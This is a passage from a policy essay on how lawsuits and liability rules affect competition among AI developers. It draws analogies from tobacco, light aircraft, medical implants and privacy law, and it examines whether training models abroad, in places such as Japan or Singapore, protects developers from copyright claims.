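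Voluntary insurance will not solve the judgment-proof problem, as Shavell also pointed out. In the example above, the start-up with $5 million would spend $4 million a year on safeguards and a fair premium for full cover, but could expect to lose only $500,000 if it went uninsured. A law requiring every developer to carry insurance would remove the advantage of going uninsured and give insurers a reason to check each product. The requirement would also make it harder to enter the market, and with few insurers willing to sell, they could in effect decide who may enter.

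### Laws that spare the small and laws that spare the large

Legislators can choose who bears these costs, for example by setting a size threshold. Illinois SB 315 requires outside audits only above a set revenue. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for companies that develop the largest models and, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost 0.4% of revenue for a company at that threshold and 10% for one with revenue of $20 million. Exempting the smaller company removes a fixed cost that would otherwise favour the larger one.

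Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). At the rate of its best month, it would have taken in $64 million a year, about an eighth of California's threshold. A revenue threshold exempts the same companies that are too poor to worry about damages, so neither audits nor lawsuits give them a strong reason to be careful. A threshold based on users would have covered Character.AI, but it would be hard to apply to developers of open models, who can't count the people running them.

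California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, applies to operators of any size and lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation. The awards grow with the number of people harmed, as injury damages do, but every operator must meet the same safety and reporting duties, which burden small operators more.

Illinois SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in 2026, would shield developers of frontier models from liability for the worst disasters, such as those killing 100 or more people, if they had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. The bill defines a frontier model as one that cost over $100 million in computing to train, so only a handful of companies would qualify. A start-up that caused the same disaster would have no shield, though a shield would be worth little to it because it could not pay for 100 deaths. The bill would therefore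 benefit developers rich enough to be worth suing, and it would reduce their incentive to prevent such disasters.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give AI developers immunity from some suits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their tool, provided the developers publish how it works and where it fails. Publishing a description costs little, so a small company selling to hospitals could qualify as easily as Google. The small company might gain more, because hospitals that now prefer a supplier able to cover their losses would have less reason to. The bill would not protect developers from suits over chatbots that talk to teenagers.

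The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products under federal law, allowing injured people and state governments to sue over defective design. Developers would pay roughly in proportion to the harm their products do, so the largest would pay the most, while small ones without insurance would either pay nothing or lose everything they own. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, extends liability more narrowly. A company that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend itself by saying that the system acted autonomously. This rule covers a start-up that adapts an open model, even if the fault was in the original.

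## What lawsuits did to other industries

Makers of cigarettes, light aircraft and medical implants faced many lawsuits decades before AI developers did, so economists have had time to study the effects. Cigarette companies agreed to pay about $250 billion and stayed very profitable. Light aircraft makers faced far smaller claims, but several almost stopped making planes.

### Cigarettes: a charge on every pack

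In the mid-1990s, US states began suing cigarette companies to recover what they had spent on sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Four states settled separately. The other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998 with the four largest companies, which had sold 98.6% of American cigarettes the year before.

After some initial payments, the tobacco companies pay the states according to their current cigarette sales, regardless of past sales. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, calculated that the state settlements together work like a tax of about 40 cents a pack.

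Tobacco companies can pass on most of a charge like this because smokers cut back only a little when prices rise. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1998) estimated that a similar national deal, which failed in Congress, would have brought governments about $13 billion a year and cost the companies only about $1 billion a year in lost profits. Smokers would have paid most of the difference.

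If only the four largest cigarette companies had been charged, a rival outside the settlement would have had a 40-cent advantage on a product that cost 20 cents to make. The negotiators therefore rewarded small companies for joining and arranged penalties for those that stayed out. A small company that joined paid nothing on sales up to 125% of its 1997 level, though this exemption didn't help companies that had sold nothing that year. The states agreed to pass laws making outsiders deposit the same amount per pack, nominally to cover future legal claims. Because outsiders, unlike members, could not deduct this money from taxable profits, Bulow and Klemperer calculated that an outsider would have to raise its price by 55 cents to cover a 35-cent deposit. They thought the laws were meant to bankrupt such companies.

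Viscusi and Hersch point out that these laws charged new companies that could not have taken part in the alleged wrongdoing. Even a company selling a completely safe cigarette would have had to pay.

The states can also lose money if outsiders grow. Once the members have lost more than two percentage points of the market to outsiders, they can claim a reduction in their payments to any state that has not enforced its law. The National Association of Attorneys General publishes the market shares behind these claims in *Tobacco Product Manufacturers Market Share and Potential NPM Adj Amounts* (2023).

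| Year | Four original signers | Companies that joined later | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 93.6% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 2003 | 83.9% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| 2017 | 84.0% | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 76.5% | 13.8% | 9.8% |

In these figures, each point lost beyond the first two allows a 3% reduction. The possible reduction for 2022 was 22%, or $1.55 billion.

The settlement did not preserve the original signers' market share, which has fallen by 22 percentage points since 1997, but they may still have gained from it, apparently by earning more from the customers they kept. According to Snyder (2007), Bulow later argued that the settlement let the companies raise prices by about $2 a carton more than they needed to cover taxes and settlement payments, an amount roughly equal to the cost of making the cigarettes. Ciliberto and Kuminoff (2010), in *Public Policy and Market Competition*, could not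 reject the hypothesis that the companies were colluding on prices. Mergers in 2004 and 2015 reduced the original four companies to two, although Viscusi and Hersch had seen "no evident shift in industry concentration" by 2010.

Unlike the tobacco settlement, Anthropic's settlement with authors is a fixed sum that doesn't rise with the company's sales, and it binds no other developer. The suits that state attorneys general have filed against OpenAI could lead to something more like the tobacco settlement if the states accept a yearly payment per user and then pass laws charging every chatbot company the same amount. OpenAI would probably find it harder than Philip Morris to pass the cost on, since its users can switch to another chatbot more easily than smokers can quit.

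The states also came to depend on the cigarette companies' survival. Many states sold bonds backed by the companies' future payments. In 2003, when a $10.2 billion verdict in Illinois threatened Philip Morris's ability to pay, the bonds lost 20% of their value. A state that relied on yearly payments from OpenAI would have a similar reason to oppose any later lawsuit that might bankrupt the company.

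### Light aircraft: claims over planes sold decades earlier

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 light aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994, according to a report by Congress's audit office described in FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in the 1980s, and Piper went into bankruptcy in 1991.

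Small-plane manufacturers mainly blamed product liability for their falling sales. A small plane can fly for more than 40 years, and its maker could face a suit over a crash at any time during those years. Claims and legal defence cost the industry $210 million a year at one point in the 1980s. That would have been less than $12,000 for each of the 18,000 planes shipped in 1978, but it was $84,000 for each of the roughly 2,500 shipped in 1985. Claims over old planes continued as sales fell, so manufacturers had to recover more of the cost from each new plane, and the higher prices reduced sales further.

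In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which bars most suits against the manufacturer of a plane more than 18 years old. According to AVweb's *GARA*, a manufacturer loses this protection if it knowingly hid information from the aviation regulator, and people who were not aboard can still sue. AOPA, the pilots' association, reported that analysts at First Equity expected the number of planes that could lead to suits to fall from about 95,000 to 26,000 in six years. Cessna resumed making piston-engined planes.

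Shipments rose to 2,816 in 2000. The audit office considered the Act the biggest cause of the recovery but also credited the strong economy and the popularity of plane-sharing schemes. Warwick reported the industry's claim that the Act had created more than 25,000 jobs. Aviation Consumer reports that the manufacturers' association admits its job figures are "soft".

The recovery is weaker evidence against lawsuits than the industry suggests. Shipments in 2000 were still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure, so liability for old planes probably wasn't the only cause of the fall. A recession and high interest rates in the early 1980s made new planes harder to afford, and buyers could choose from thousands of used ones. AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) celebrates the Act but also says that many factors played a part. These figures include no comparison with a similar industry that faced fewer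 lawsuits, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall the lawsuits caused.

Liability for planes already sold should have given newcomers an advantage, because a new manufacturer has none. Cirrus and Lancair, which were not making production aircraft in the early 1990s, entered the market later. But new companies also had to expect decades of claims over the planes they were about to sell. The Act shortened that period for them as well as for Cessna.

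According to AVweb, the Act also shifted lawsuits to parts makers, mechanics, dealers and others whom it did not protect in the same way. Many of these businesses are presumably smaller than Cessna. Protecting AI developers could similarly shift injury suits to the start-ups and hospitals that use their models.

A time limit on claims would most benefit AI developers who publish their models' weights, because people may still be running those weights years later, just as they still fly old planes.

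### Medical implants: suppliers that stopped selling

Makers of medical implants lost access to some materials because of lawsuits against their suppliers. Vitek, which made jaw implants with Teflon from DuPont, went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont. DuPont then stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

DuPont had little reason to keep selling plastic to implant makers. If a supplier makes a profit of $20,000 a year from those sales and has a 1% chance each year of facing lawsuits that would cost $40 million to defend, its expected legal cost is $400,000 a year, 20 times its profit, even if it wins every case. It could charge more, but it may prefer to sell the same plastic to makers of other products, such as frying pans.

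Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured the effect with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same years in a similar unaffected group. They found that the rise in suppliers' legal risk greatly reduced innovation in implants, so suits against the suppliers hurt the implant makers. The rise had no significant effect on patents for the polymers themselves, presumably because the suppliers had plenty of other customers.

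Suits against the device makers themselves had a milder effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) compared lawsuits with new products at leading medical device companies. Companies introduced fewer new products in the categories where plaintiffs were suing, even if they weren't defendants, but not in other categories, and their patenting did not slow down. The suits also seemed to lead companies to develop safer devices, which is the effect that supporters of lawsuits against AI developers hope for. The study covers only leading companies, so it can't show whether small ones were forced out of the market.

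The largest AI developers are unlikely to lose their suppliers in this way, because Nvidia and the cloud companies make too much money from AI to leave. A small company that builds a medical or companion chatbot on somebody else's model is more vulnerable. Its fees may be trivial to the supplier, and a single injury suit could cost the supplier more than it would ever earn from that company. A start-up that has already downloaded an open model is safer, since it can keep using that version.

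### Copyright rulings and investment in start-ups

In August 2008 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the cable company Cablevision could let customers record television programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. Start-ups that stored customers' files online could expect the same reasoning to protect them. Lerner (2011), in *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment*, estimated that the ruling led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion in extra venture investment in American cloud computing companies, according to Techdirt's *Study Shows How SOPA/PIPA Will Harm Investment In Key Innovations* (2011).

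CCIA, which has since filed a brief supporting Databricks, paid for the research. CCIA's members included Google and Microsoft, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011). Techdirt liked the result but wondered how much of the increase the ruling had caused. Cloud computing was growing quickly anyway, and the financial crisis hit a few weeks after the ruling.

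*Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) used more comparisons. It compared the United States with Europe, where French and German courts had taken the opposite view, European countries with one another, and the regions of different US appeals courts. The last comparison helps because a financial crisis or a fashion for cloud computing should affect all American regions, while the ruling was binding only in the New York court's region. An earlier version by Borek, Christensen and colleagues concluded that rulings on the scope of copyright can have economically and statistically significant effects on investment.

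These studies most closely match the argument over fair use because they concern how copyright risk affects investment in technology companies. But they measure total investment, so they don't show whether start-ups gained on larger companies. If the same ruling had brought even more money to Google, start-ups could have received more investment and still fallen further behind.

Cablevision was a large company, and start-ups benefited from its court victory without paying its legal fees. A settlement helps them much less. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement ended the case against it before an appeals court could rule, so other developers remained as unsure about the law on pirated books as before.

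Carrier (2012), in *Copyright and innovation*, studied a case that the copyright owners won. He interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents who had worked in digital music when the record labels sued Napster and in the years afterwards. According to Geist (2012), in *Copyright and Innovation*, Carrier concluded that the industry had lost innovation, venture capital, markets, licensing deals and what he called "magic" because of the litigation.

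In 2003 Universal and EMI sued Hummer Winblad, a venture firm that had backed Napster. Investors normally risk only the money they put in, so the suit gave them reason to fear backing later start-ups in the field.

Carrier (2013) sent all 31 people the quotations he planned to use, and 28 confirmed them or suggested small changes. This shows that the quotations were accurate, but not that the people were right about what would have happened without the suits. People who lost money in digital music had the same reason to blame the labels that ROSS's founders had to blame Westlaw. According to Techdirt's *RIAA*, the record industry's general counsel, Steven Marks, called the idea that the suits stifled innovation a myth and described the labels' move to digital music as a success. Both accounts could be partly true, since the labels could succeed online while many independent start-ups failed.

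### Privacy law: customers that dropped small vendors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It required companies to change how they handled personal data and threatened them with fines, so it burdened them before any court had awarded damages. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%.

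*Privacy & market concentration*, an earlier draft by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), reports that the websites were more likely to drop small vendors, which raised the market's relative concentration by 17%. Johnson and colleagues also report that websites facing larger penalties dropped more vendors. This suggests that they were reacting to legal risk, because a website worried about how a vendor handles its visitors' data can easily remove a little-known company and keep Google.

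Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, also found that concentration rose after the law took effect. Most vendors lost market share across the more than 110,000 websites they followed for 18 months. Websites with visitors outside the EU, whom the law did not cover, also reduced their connections to vendors.

Johnson and colleagues found that the overall shift had faded by the end of 2018 but lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Therefore, only the advertising result is evidence of entrenchment.

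Hospitals and other business customers could react the same way to lawsuits over AI, and small developers would then lose sales even if no one sued them.

### Why the results differ

Cigarette companies and aircraft makers both faced heavy claims. The cigarette companies' payments shrank whenever their sales did, but the aircraft makers' costs depended on planes they had sold decades earlier. AI developers that have to pay for past copying resemble the aircraft makers, except that leading developers such as Anthropic have growing revenue. If a developer's revenue were falling, the same bill would take up a larger share of its income each year, as happened to Cessna.

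Whether newcomers had to pay also mattered. Without state laws that made outsiders pay too, the tobacco settlement would have given them a large price advantage, and the companies that signed it worked hard to prevent that. AI copyright cases could make newcomers pay without any legislation. A settlement binds only its parties, but an appeals court ruling that training requires a licence would apply to every developer in the court's region, including those founded after the suit began. Critics who fear entrenchment therefore have more reason to worry about such a ruling than about another $1.5 billion settlement.

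Lawsuits may hurt small companies most by causing other businesses to stop dealing with them. DuPont stopped supplying implant makers, investors reportedly avoided music start-ups, and websites removed small vendors. The evidence for this effect is also better than for the others, because studies by Galasso and Luo and by Lerner and Rafert compared affected groups with similar unaffected ones. The effect doesn't depend on who wins in court. Something similar may have happened to Character.AI when 28 possible partners and buyers looked at its legal trouble, and insurers that exclude AI claims are withdrawing in a similar way.

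In 1998 Congress responded to the loss of implant materials with a law protecting suppliers that had no part in designing or selling the implant. A similar law for AI could keep investors, cloud companies and model developers willing to deal with start-ups, but it would make it harder for injured people to collect anything when a start-up goes bankrupt. Courts would have to decide whether a company in Google's position in the Character.AI suits was only a supplier or had helped build the product.

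## Whether companies train abroad to avoid suits, and whether it protects them

A developer that wants to avoid American copyright suits by training abroad needs a country whose law allows the training. Japan and Singapore are the usual suggestions because both changed their copyright law partly to attract AI work.

### Where the law allows training

Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let anyone use a work without permission if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Reading a novel counts as enjoying it in this sense, but extracting statistical patterns from it with a program does not. According to the Japanese chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide, the exception covers commercial developers, lets them pass datasets on to others and gives owners no way to opt out. It also does not require developers to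 have obtained the works lawfully.

The exception covers use only to the extent necessary, so it might not have covered Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books, which the company didn't need for any training run. It also does not apply when a developer trains a model further to reproduce somebody's work, or when the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the owner's interests, though the meaning of that phrase is partly unsettled. A developer that knowingly collects data from a pirate site runs a greater risk of liability for what its model later produces. A website's terms of use may still bind a developer that has agreed to them.

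Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis". The Singapore Academy of Law (2026), in *Reform of Copyright Infringement in Light of Generative AI*, thinks this covers training, though no court has ruled on the question. A developer that relies on the exception does not have to produce evidence about how training affects the market for the works, the most disputed question in the American cases. However, *AI Training and Copyright Infringement* (Hays, 2024) explains that the developer must have lawful access to the works, or at least not know that its access was unlawful. Anthropic would have found it hard to claim that it didn't know its access was unlawful.

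The table compares these rules with those of four other places.

| | Commercial training without permission | Can owners opt out? | Must access be lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes, probably | No | Yes, unless the developer didn't know |
| European Union | Yes, unless the owner has opted out | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No, only non-commercial research | Not applicable | Yes |
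| Australia | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| United States | Undecided, depends on fair use | No formal system | Undecided, but one judge rejected a pirated library |

The two lenient countries may become less lenient. Three of Japan's biggest newspaper publishers have sued Perplexity, an American company whose product answers questions from web pages, and Chambers expects the cases to clarify how far Article 30-4 goes. In August 2026 Japan also published a voluntary code under which developers should disclose information about their training data or explain why they won't.

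Singapore opened a public consultation on AI and copyright the same month, according to The Straits Times' *Can copyrighted works be used to train AI?* The government had already refused to let technology companies copy works that owners keep behind technical barriers, according to a later article by Hays for CEPA, a Washington think tank. A developer that spent two years building a data centre in either country could find the rules stricter by the time the centre opened.

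### Whether anyone has moved

Rättzén, who described the loophole for training abroad, wrote in 2024 that he had not yet seen developers relocate. No frontier developer is publicly known to have since moved a training run to Japan or Singapore to avoid suits. This is weak evidence that none has, because a developer that admitted this motive would give plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

*Permission to learn*, from the British think tank Onward, argues that the UK's copyright rules are already pushing developers to train in the United States, Japan and Singapore. It points out that neither ChatGPT nor Claude was trained in Britain, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that would probably have trained at home whatever British law said. Onward's better example is Stability AI, a London company that trained its models entirely outside the UK, though it may have done so to rent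 enough chips.

Australia provides stronger evidence that copyright rules affect where companies train. The government has ruled out a copyright exception for AI training, which effectively prevents American companies from training there, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, OpenAI call for Australia to relax ban on training of AI models*. Anthropic and OpenAI asked a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 to relax the rules. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said the company could not build a training centre under current law, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). The deputy prime minister denied that OpenAI had issued an ultimatum.

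These statements come from companies that want the law changed, but they are plausible, because a developer that trains outside Australia loses little if it can still sell to Australians. The Legal 500's *Australia's AI Copyright Challenges* (2026) warns that Australia could end up consuming AI instead of creating it. OpenAI has agreed to take capacity in a planned Sydney data centre, and a project in Queensland has named Anthropic as a partner. Strict copyright law has evidently not kept all their computing out of Australia, presumably because a data centre can answer customers' questions without training anything.

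Australia could soon provide evidence of whether copyright law affects where companies train models. Leaked slides show that officials there are considering a copyright exception with an opt-out. If the government adopts it and OpenAI then trains a large model in Australia, copyright law would be a likely reason. If OpenAI still trains in Texas, its complaint about copyright will look more like lobbying.

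Neither case shows companies leaving a country because of lawsuits. Developers avoid strict countries where they already did little training, and they still train in the United States, where copyright owners have filed most of the suits. Current legal exposure there does not seem to be leading them to leave, but two of the main US rulings on generative AI favoured the developers, so nobody knows what they would do after a serious defeat.

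### Chips and power

Companies move training across borders when they have a strong enough reason. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. These cases show that a developer can train a large model far from its headquarters, and that the supply of chips can matter more than distance.

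A developer that left the United States to avoid copyright suits would be leaving the country with the most AI chips. It would also need the American government to allow chip exports to its new location. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including Singapore, but exempted Japan and other close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later. A future administration could issue a similar rule to keep training in the United States.

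Singapore is also short of land and power. It paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 until early 2022, and in 2024 it announced room for at least 300 megawatts of capacity for all users. OpenAI and its partners planned 1.2 gigawatts, four times as much, for a single site in Abilene, Texas. Japan has more room, but it imports most of its fuel and its electricity is expensive. Either country could host a smaller model, such as a music generator or a legal search tool, which needs far less power. Relocation is therefore most practical for companies like Suno, although most of the warnings about it come from frontier developers.

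CCIA, the technology trade association, relies on a survey it commissioned from the consultancy Europe Economics, in which 66% of respondents said that projects would have to take place in other countries if those countries protected text and data mining and the UK did not. Only 25% said "many" projects would. Companies answering such a survey have an interest in alarming ministers, and they risk nothing if they later stay in the UK.

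Publishers have also paid for a review by the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum, presented in the News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails* (2026), of three studies that predicted gains from weaker copyright. The reviewers found that none demonstrated a net economic benefit for the UK, and they consider computing power, energy and skills bigger constraints than copyright. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* calls the effect of current copyright law on the economy uncertain. In March 2026 ministers stopped favouring a broad training exception, so a developer that trains commercially in Britain still needs another legal basis.

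### The claim about patents and start-ups

Supporters of looser copyright law often say that countries with permissive laws produce 38% more AI patents and 32% more AI ventures a month than restrictive ones. Douzenis repeats both figures in *Copyright, AI training and the economics of innovation*, an article for the consultancy Oxford Economics that presents the company's own study of seven Asia-Pacific countries.

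The figures come from Peukert (2025), *Copyright and the Dynamics of Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper by an economist who also proposed a compulsory licence for training. He sorted countries into three groups by how much copying their law allows, then compared their AI publications, open-source projects, patent filings and new companies, using regressions that controlled for income, population and research spending. In an article for CEPA, he calls the result an association and asks whether America's lead in AI might be a coincidence.

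His results can't show that looser copyright law produces more AI, because countries that already have, or badly want, an AI industry are more likely to change their law to help it. Singapore's minister told parliament in 2021 that the exception would support the country's efforts to grow its AI sector. Some of the association is probably due to ambition, subsidies or universities that would have attracted AI companies anyway.

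Peukert's grouping of countries is also questionable. It puts the UK in the permissive group with the United States and Japan, while Onward and CCIA cite the UK as an example of restrictive law. British law allows commercial developers much less than Japanese law does. The UK has many AI start-ups, so moving it to another group could noticeably change the figures.

This study measures what the law permits, not how often owners sue, so even a perfect version would not answer the question about lawsuits. The United States is in the most permissive group, and developers face the largest claims there. If its patents and start-ups help raise that group's average, the heaviest litigation has so far coexisted with very high output.

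A better test would follow Japan before and after 2019, or Singapore before and after 2021, and compare each with similar countries that did not change their copyright law. Lerner and Rafert used such comparisons to study the Cablevision ruling. South Korea could be in the comparison group. A bill introduced there in 2021 to create an exception had still not passed by October 2024, according to Hays, yet Naver and LG have trained their own large language models.

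Oxford Economics' *How Copyright Frameworks Influence AI Competitiveness* (2026) found that countries with clearer and more flexible rules tended to do better in AI research and development, but it also stresses that infrastructure, talent and investment remain critical. The study covers only seven countries, so it is hard to separate these influences. Singapore, for example, has both flexible law and excellent infrastructure, and Douzenis acknowledges that Australia's modest record in frontier research has many causes. Oxford Economics presents the study as a consulting report from a team that offers analysis "to influence policy", but it names no client on the report's web page, so readers can't judge whether the client had a stake in the answer.

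### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The best legal test so far of training abroad comes from England. Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of pictures from the internet, including many from the photo agency Getty Images. Getty sued Stability in London and in the United States, where most of the training took place.

Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures, but argued that it had copied none of them in the UK. British copyright law covers only copying in the UK. Getty hoped to prove that some copying had happened there, because some of Stability's staff worked in Britain. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability had kept limited records, and Getty, in the rush to trial, failed to properly follow up leads in the documents it received. Stability's witnesses then gave fairly convincing evidence that the company had done all the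 training on cloud servers outside the UK and had no need to download the datasets to British computers. Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial.

The English court therefore never decided whether training without a licence infringes copyright. The location of its servers protected Stability, even though it was a London company with British employees. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can avoid British copyright law by training outside the UK.

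Getty also made an argument that did not depend on where the training happened. Under Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model was such an article, so Stability infringed by making it available for download in Britain.

On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, like model weights, can be an article. But she held that an article is an infringing copy only if it has at some point contained a copy, and that the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works, according to Sidley's *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*. Using infringing copies to make an article does not make that article an infringing copy.

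The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* sets out what the appeal will leave undecided. If Getty wins, British copyright law could in effect contain a market access rule, though Parliament did not pass it as one.

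Such a rule would mostly burden developers who release their model weights, as would a win for the artists suing Stability in the United States. Downloading Stable Diffusion in the UK brings the weights into the country, whereas ChatGPT users there receive only its answers.

Training abroad also did not protect Stability in the country where it trained. Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* reports that Getty announced after the judgment that it would use the English findings in its American suit, including the one on where Stability had used its pictures. The evidence that defeated the claim in London now helps Getty show that American law covers the copying. A developer that trained in Japan would not have this problem if it kept within Japan's copyright exception.

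### Selling into the European Union

The EU has tried to hold AI developers who want European customers to its copyright rules wherever they train their models. Article 53 of its AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect owners' opt-outs. Recital 106, in the Act's introduction, adds that the duty applies wherever the copying took place, so that no developer gains an advantage from lower standards elsewhere. The Next Web's *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers’ copyright fight* (2026) calls this the US government's argument "written backwards", since both concern competitors who follow looser rules.

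If a newspaper in Milan blocks AI crawlers and reserves its rights, a developer that copies its archive on servers in Osaka may still act lawfully in Japan, which has no opt-out. But if the developer then sells a model trained on the archive in Italy, it appears to break the AI Act, because it did not respect the reservation.

The newspaper may still be unable to collect anything. The Act puts the European Commission in charge of enforcing this duty and gives copyright owners no right to damages. The newspaper would have to sue under Italian copyright law, and the developer would answer that it copied nothing in Italy. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a rule that the articles don't contain, so Recital 106 may not be enough to win the case.

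The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of its 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, less than a tenth of what it agreed to pay American authors. The Commission might also restrict the model's sale, which would cost a large developer far more. The duty therefore gives developers a serious reason to respect opt-outs, but it is not a substitute for a lawsuit.

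Rättzén wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether other countries would copy the EU, though Brazil had indicated that it intended to. If more did, he warned, developers would face several conflicting laws for one training run. He suggests a rule like the one in patent law, where the owner of a patented process can often block imports of products made with it in countries where the patent doesn't apply. Countries agreed on that rule by treaty, and he wants a similar agreement for copyright. It would close the loophole for every country that signed, but negotiations would probably take many years.

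### GEMA v. OpenAI

A developer that complies with the law where it trains can still infringe through the model itself. GEMA, the German royalty society, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics when given simple requests.

In November 2025 the court ruled for GEMA. It held that GPT-4 had memorised the lyrics and that this amounted to reproducing them. It also held that the text and data mining exception, which allows copying for analysis, did not apply, because a model that can output a song's lyrics goes beyond analysis. OpenAI has appealed, and the case may reach the EU's highest court.

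If the ruling stands, training in Osaka or Texas offers little protection in Germany, because the claim concerns the finished model and its answers to German users. A developer could reduce the risk without relocating, either by removing duplicate texts from its training data, which makes memorisation less likely, or by filtering answers.

The Munich and London judgments differ on whether a model contains copies, but they rest on different evidence. GEMA could show the court the words of its songs. Getty had dropped its claims about particular outputs after Stability agreed to block certain prompts, leaving it to argue about the model as a whole. An adviser to the EU's highest court has since suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court often follows such advice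 but doesn't have to.

### Training in one country and selling in another

In his report on global copyright risks, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center summarises, Anupam Chander also asked whether a company could avoid liability by training a model lawfully in one country and offering it in another where the training would have infringed. On present evidence it can in Britain, unless Getty wins its appeal. In the EU the company risks a fine, and in Germany it also risks a suit over material its model has memorised.

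In the United States, whether training abroad protects a company may depend on whether a model counts as a copy. American courts generally don't apply copyright law to copying abroad. But Section 602 of the copyright statute, which resembles the British rule on imports, forbids importing copies without the owner's permission if making them would have infringed American copyright law had it applied. If the artists suing Stability AI persuade an American court that a model contains copies of their pictures, a developer that trains in Singapore could infringe by bringing the weights into the United States. It could try to avoid this by keeping the weights on foreign servers and sending Americans only the model's output.

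Training abroad would not protect a company if its model's answers themselves infringed. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld damages of about $3 million against Poland's state broadcaster, which had streamed 51 television episodes to American viewers without the American rights. The broadcaster's servers were in Poland, but the court held that showing the programmes on American screens infringed American copyright. Disney could use the same reasoning against a foreign company whose image generator draws Darth Vader for a customer in Ohio.

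### MiniMax and Seedance

In September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, a Shanghai company, in Los Angeles over Hailuo, a service that generates videos from short descriptions. They say Hailuo lets users make clips of their characters and that MiniMax advertised it with such clips. An American court can usually hear a case like this if the company deliberately sells to Americans, even if it has no office in the country.

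Collecting damages is harder. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American money judgments since 2017, but 2021 guidance from China's Supreme People's Court left out intellectual property cases. If MiniMax didn't pay an American award, the studios would have to collect from its assets outside China.

Plaintiffs who win an American judgment against MiniMax might be able to collect in Hong Kong, where the company raised more than $600 million by listing its shares in January 2026. Courts there can enforce foreign money judgments, including American ones, but normally only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or took part in the case. That gives a Chinese company a reason not to appear in the American court. But a company that wants American customers and international investors may not want an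 unpaid judgment against it. MiniMax earned most of its revenue outside mainland China before it listed, so it has more to lose than a company that sells only at home.

The studios pressured ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, without waiting for a judgment. In February 2026 ByteDance released a video generator called Seedance 2.0 in China, and clips of Hollywood actors and characters spread quickly online. Disney and Paramount sent letters demanding that it stop using their characters, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. In March, The Information reported that the company had postponed the worldwide launch. According to TechCrunch, ByteDance then began offering the model through its video editor, CapCut, in a few countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, with restrictions on real faces and protected characters.

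ByteDance is easier to pressure than most Chinese developers because it has American staff and a stake in TikTok's American business that a court could reach. Its response is therefore better evidence about large companies with global ambitions than about foreign developers in general. A small company with no assets outside China and few paying users abroad could ignore such letters. A group that publishes its weights anonymously could ignore them too, and people in the United States could still download its model.

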